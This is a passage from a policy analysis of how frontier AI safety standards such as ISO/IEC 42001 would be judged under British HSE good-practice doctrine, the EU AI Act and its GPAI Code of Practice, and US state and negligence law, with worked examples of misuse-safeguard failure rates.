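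The European Commission has also proposed replacing the regulation that has governed European standards since 2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, among the problems with the current system. The proposal would add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness and change how the Commission uses common specifications. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so any request for frontier AI standards in the next year or so would probably have to go through the existing system.

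## Whether regulators and courts would accept these standards as good practice

Until new standards arrive, regulators and courts will have to judge frontier developers against existing documents. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, has unusually detailed guidance on when such documents count as good practice. A regulator that approved frontier models could borrow HSE's reasoning, although HSE does not approve them itself.

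### What HSE asks of a standard

HSE gives most weight to its approved codes of practice. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), if prosecutors prove that a company did not follow a relevant part of such a code, the court will find the company at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way. A company that follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers. ISO and IEC standards do not have this status, although HSE may recognise one as good practice after checking what it contains.

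HSE's checks are fairly demanding. The standard must define its scope and be specific enough for an inspector to tell whether a company follows it. It must consider risks to individuals and society, costs and benefits, and how far the precautions control the risks. It should also put removing the hazard first, then engineering controls, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. For example, a saw that stops when someone opens its cover is better than one with a sign telling workers to switch it off first.

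HSE expects new installations to meet current good practice. When a committee tightens a standard, owners of existing plants should upgrade if reasonably practicable. Frontier developers replace their models so often that an inspector could treat most models as new installations. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, but does not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

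The good-practice guidance does not mention certification, so a certificate has no special standing under it. A certified management system would still help British employers show that they have met their separate legal duty to arrange for the planning, monitoring and review of their precautions. But HSE defines good practice as standards for controlling risk, and a company that reviews its precautions diligently may still have chosen weak ones.

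### Three documents against HSE's conditions

The table applies HSE's conditions to the two AI standards and to a hypothetical performance standard for misuse safeguards. The hypothetical standard is the minimum suggested earlier, which requires the upper bound on attackers' success rate to be below 1% in tests using attacks that an independent laboratory keeps secret.

| HSE's condition | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 | Performance standard for misuse |
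|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the case | Partly, as it covers AI in general | Partly, as it covers AI in general | Yes for misuse, no for theft or loss of control |
| Clearly specified | Yes, as a process | Weakly, as it is only advice | Yes |
| Considers how much control the precautions achieve | No, the developer decides | No, the developer decides | Yes, for the attacks tested |
| Considers society's risks, costs and benefits | Leaves the weighing to the developer | Leaves the weighing to the developer | Only if the committee weighed them when it set the limit |
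| Puts removing the hazard before procedures | No | No | No, any method may pass |
| Current | Mostly, as processes date slowly | Mostly, as processes date slowly | Only while the laboratory updates its attacks |
| Enough by itself where disaster is possible | No | No | No |

ISO/IEC 42001 is weakest on which precautions should come first. Most of its controls are procedural, the kind HSE wants companies to rely on least. ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds, lists removing the source of a risk as an option, but it also lists taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, and it does not rank the options. An inspector who wanted a developer to remove dangerous material from its training data before relying on staff to review suspicious accounts would find little support in either document.

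The performance standard also fails this condition, because a developer could pass by adding a filter while leaving the dangerous knowledge in the model. A committee could fix this by requiring developers to explain why they had not removed the knowledge first. The standard's limited scope is harder to fix, since a model that resists every attack through its public website is still dangerous if someone steals the weights.

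A measured level would also help under HSE's rule on alternatives, which lets a company depart from good practice if it can assure HSE that the risk is no greater than it would be under good practice. Suppose a developer drops its output filter because it has trained the model on data without the dangerous biology. Under the performance standard, testers could attack both versions and compare the results. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no level to compare against, so the developer could only show that it had followed a similar process.

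I therefore expect an HSE-style regulator to recognise ISO/IEC 42001 as good practice for managing AI work, and a sound performance standard as good practice for one kind of safeguard.

 

### Where no good practice exists

Britain already regulates some industries where good practice is missing or inadequate. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, calls good practice the minimum standard for compliance but warns that it may not exist for some hazards. It also says that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. Frontier AI has the same problem, because most of the people at risk from a biological attack are neither the developer's staff nor its customers.

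In these cases the company must make its own argument. It reviews how accidents could happen, follows any applicable good practice, looks for other ways to reduce the risk, and adopts every further measure that is reasonably practicable. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the most hazardous chemical sites must include this argument in a safety report. This approach is close to the reasoned-case view, except that the company must keep adding precautions until the next one is not worth its cost.

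Suppose developer B, whose safeguards fail 0.4% of the time, faces 50,000 attempts a year. About 200 succeed. A second filter costing $20 million a year would cut that number to 5. If one success in a million leads to a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, the filter prevents an expected $195 million of damage a year, and B should clearly buy it. If only one success in 100 million does, the filter prevents about $2 million a year, and B could argue that the cost is out of proportion to the risk. B might still lose in a British court, because British courts excuse a company only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the risk.

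B has an obvious reason to prefer the lower estimate, and nobody can prove it wrong. Because HSE prefers sound engineering to arguments about probability, an inspector could ask why B has one filter when its competitors have two, without first settling how many successful attackers go on to build a weapon. B could not answer by citing its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires similar judgements. Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control the remaining risks, and then give users information and training, which is much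 the same order of precautions as HSE's.

Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance. A company selling a hiring program might decide before testing that its error rates for men and women may differ by at most two percentage points. The Act does not set that limit, but it prevents the company from running the test first and then choosing a threshold that the program meets.

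Frontier models as such fall under Article 55 rather than these articles. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those at the frontier whose harms could spread widely. The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Article 55 does not specify how far they must reduce the risk, nor does it repeat Article 9's requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.

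### How the Code of Practice fills the gap

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, supplies the missing test. Developers that sign may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are too high, they must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again.

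The developer sets the criteria. For each of four dangers (loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a qualitative estimate such as "unlikely" and "high impact" is enough.

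CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises that developers must fix their criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance when a release date approaches. This is better than an unwritten policy. However, the Code also lets developers update their frameworks if they record what changed and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Developer B could still loosen its limit between releases, but officials would see the change and could challenge the reasons.

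The Code requires safeguards against misuse to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Before release, B would have to send the AI Office a report justifying in detail why the remaining risk was acceptable and stating the conditions under which that justification would fail and the limitations of its safeguards. If attackers then found a method that worked 10% of the time, B would have to update the report. ISO/IEC 42001 requires B to record some of this information, but not to defend it to a public authority.

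The Code is more exact about theft. Developers must protect their models against outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. This requirement describes an opponent that the defences must withstand, and a committee could write a similar sentence about a team trying to misuse a model. It is not a complete performance standard, because it has no test method or pass mark. Developers are exempt from the security commitment if their model is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

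The Code's rules on management come closest to ISO/IEC 42001. They require developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risk. A developer can satisfy them by giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. ISO/IEC 42001 requires clear responsibilities but not this separation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns these rules into a detailed checklist, which shows that it is much easier to spell out management duties than to specify how strong a safeguard must be.

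The Code also recognises that developers may be able to rely on international standards "to the extent they cover" its provisions. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could therefore save a developer some work on responsibilities, resources and records, but the developer would still have to justify the remaining risk.

### Who decides what is state of the art

The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for evaluating models, modelling how harm could happen and estimating the risk. For safeguards, it requires "appropriate" measures, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A recital adds that developers will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

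The Code gives "best practice" and "state of the art" unusual meanings. It defines best practice as the methods that frontier developers themselves accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. Article 8's "generally acknowledged" state of the art sounds much closer to what most experts already accept. Consensus standards are better at recording accepted practice than at keeping up with the forefront, so a developer that met a future standard could meet the state of the art in the ordinary sense but not as the Code defines it.

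Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to identify the forefront. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that developers' own practice cannot settle the question, and that scientific discussion among a wider group of experts should. They take three criteria from EU legal precedent: a measure must be available, meaning developers can feasibly adopt it; its burden must be proportionate to its effectiveness; and outsiders must be able to verify the claims made for it.

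The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by some of the co-authors, explains how this could work. Anyone could submit evidence for a new measure. The AI Office, with help from its Scientific Panel, would decide whether the measure qualified and add it to a register that restricts access to sensitive details. If a university showed that a new way of filtering training data removed dangerous knowledge cheaply, the AI Office could start expecting it within months, without waiting for a standards committee.

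ISO/IEC 42001 would pass the first criterion easily and probably the second. It does less well on the third because, although an auditor can verify that a company follows the process, the standard contains no testable claim about how well safeguards work. A measured pass mark would provide one, and keeping the attacks secret need not disqualify it, since The Future Society accepts partial disclosure where publishing a method would make it less effective.

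The register would resemble HSE's recognised good practice, with a regulator choosing from what experts and industry produce. Its main weakness is the work involved. Every disputed measure would need a scientific judgement about effectiveness and cost, and developers would have good reason to dispute the expensive ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the experts who led the chapter's drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules, but still wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with higher pay and faster hiring.

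### The legal weight of the Code

A company that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Recital 117 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The AI Office can therefore examine a signatory's case on its facts without first having to disprove conformity.

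Signing still has practical benefits. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may consider those commitments when setting a fine. Developers that do not sign must show that they comply by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information. Such a developer could submit its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the AI Office would presumably still ask how the developer had assessed and reduced the risk of a biological attack.

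Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

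It is too early to know how strictly the AI Office will read words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". Developers will learn more from the first justification it rejects than from the Code's text. If it never rejects one, the Code will in practice let developers set their own levels, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does, though with more disclosure.

### American law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is the closest American counterpart. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best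 practices" into the framework.

SB 53 gives standards a role without making any of them a benchmark. A developer could describe its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and explain how it uses the standard without having to show that the standard was strict enough. Suppose developer B published its limit of 1 in 100 and then released a model whose safeguards failed 3% of the time. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation because B had broken its own framework. If B stayed within the limit, SB 53 would give the attorney general no obvious way to object that the limit was too loose.

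Other states have gone further in rewarding companies for following process standards. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allowed a company that found and fixed its own violation to defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI risk framework. But that law concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, so the defence may have changed.

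Texas has a similar provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk-management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would plausibly qualify. But the Texas prohibitions mostly depend on intent, so the defence would rarely matter to a developer whose model helped an attacker against the developer's wishes.

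American courts can also judge a developer under ordinary negligence law, where industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey, and neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

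A jury could reason the same way about a developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and one weak filter, particularly if a better filter was cheap and available. The certificate might help the developer show that it had taken the risk seriously. It could also hurt the developer's case, because the audited records might reveal that managers knew the failure rate and accepted it. But a court usually hears such a case after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer could pay. Negligence law is therefore a poor substitute for a regulator who can object before release.

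### Whether a minimum becomes a ceiling

The main danger in recognising a weak standard is that companies will do only what it requires. If a regulator accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of adequate safeguards, developer A would have no legal reason to keep its strict limit. A performance standard could have the same effect. A developer whose safeguards failed 0.1% of the time might let that rate rise towards 1% if the law treated any rate below 1% as equally good.

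The usual reply is that good practice is a minimum. HSE expects companies to meet it and can ask for more, especially where one event could harm many people. This is correct doctrine, but the strength of the reply depends on which legal rule applies.

| Document | What a company gains by following it | Whether the authority can ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| British approved code of practice | Compliance on the matters it covers | Yes, on other matters |
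| ISO standard that HSE recognises | Often enough in ordinary cases | Yes, particularly for high hazards |
| EU harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity | Yes, but the authority has to disprove conformity |
| GPAI Code of Practice | A way to demonstrate compliance | Yes, case by case |
| ISO/IEC 42001 under SB 53 | Material for its published framework | Mostly only whether it follows and accurately describes the framework |
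| Recognised framework under the Texas law | Part of a defence | No, if the defence succeeds |

The risk that standards act as a ceiling is greater towards the bottom of the table, where the law explicitly rewards following a process. A Texas judge cannot disregard a statutory defence just because the framework behind it sets no level of safety. In Britain, the risk comes more from habit, because a busy inspector will be tempted to treat an unusual case like the many that good practice settles.

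Having no recognised minimum is also a risk, because the benchmark then tends to become whatever developers already do. The best of the ranked models would already meet a 1% limit on the success rate of attacks like those in Gray Swan's November contest, but the worst would have to improve more than tenfold. Attackers seeking to cause a catastrophe can choose the weakest model on the market, so improving the weakest models may matter more than the risk that a few careful developers become less careful.

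The EU could limit the danger through the annex that links a harmonised standard to particular provisions of the law. If the Commission requested a standard on testing misuse safeguards, it could link that standard to the duty in Article 55 to evaluate models, but not to the separate duty to mitigate systemic risks. A developer that met the standard would be presumed to have tested its model properly, but would still have to persuade the AI Office that the remaining risk was acceptable.
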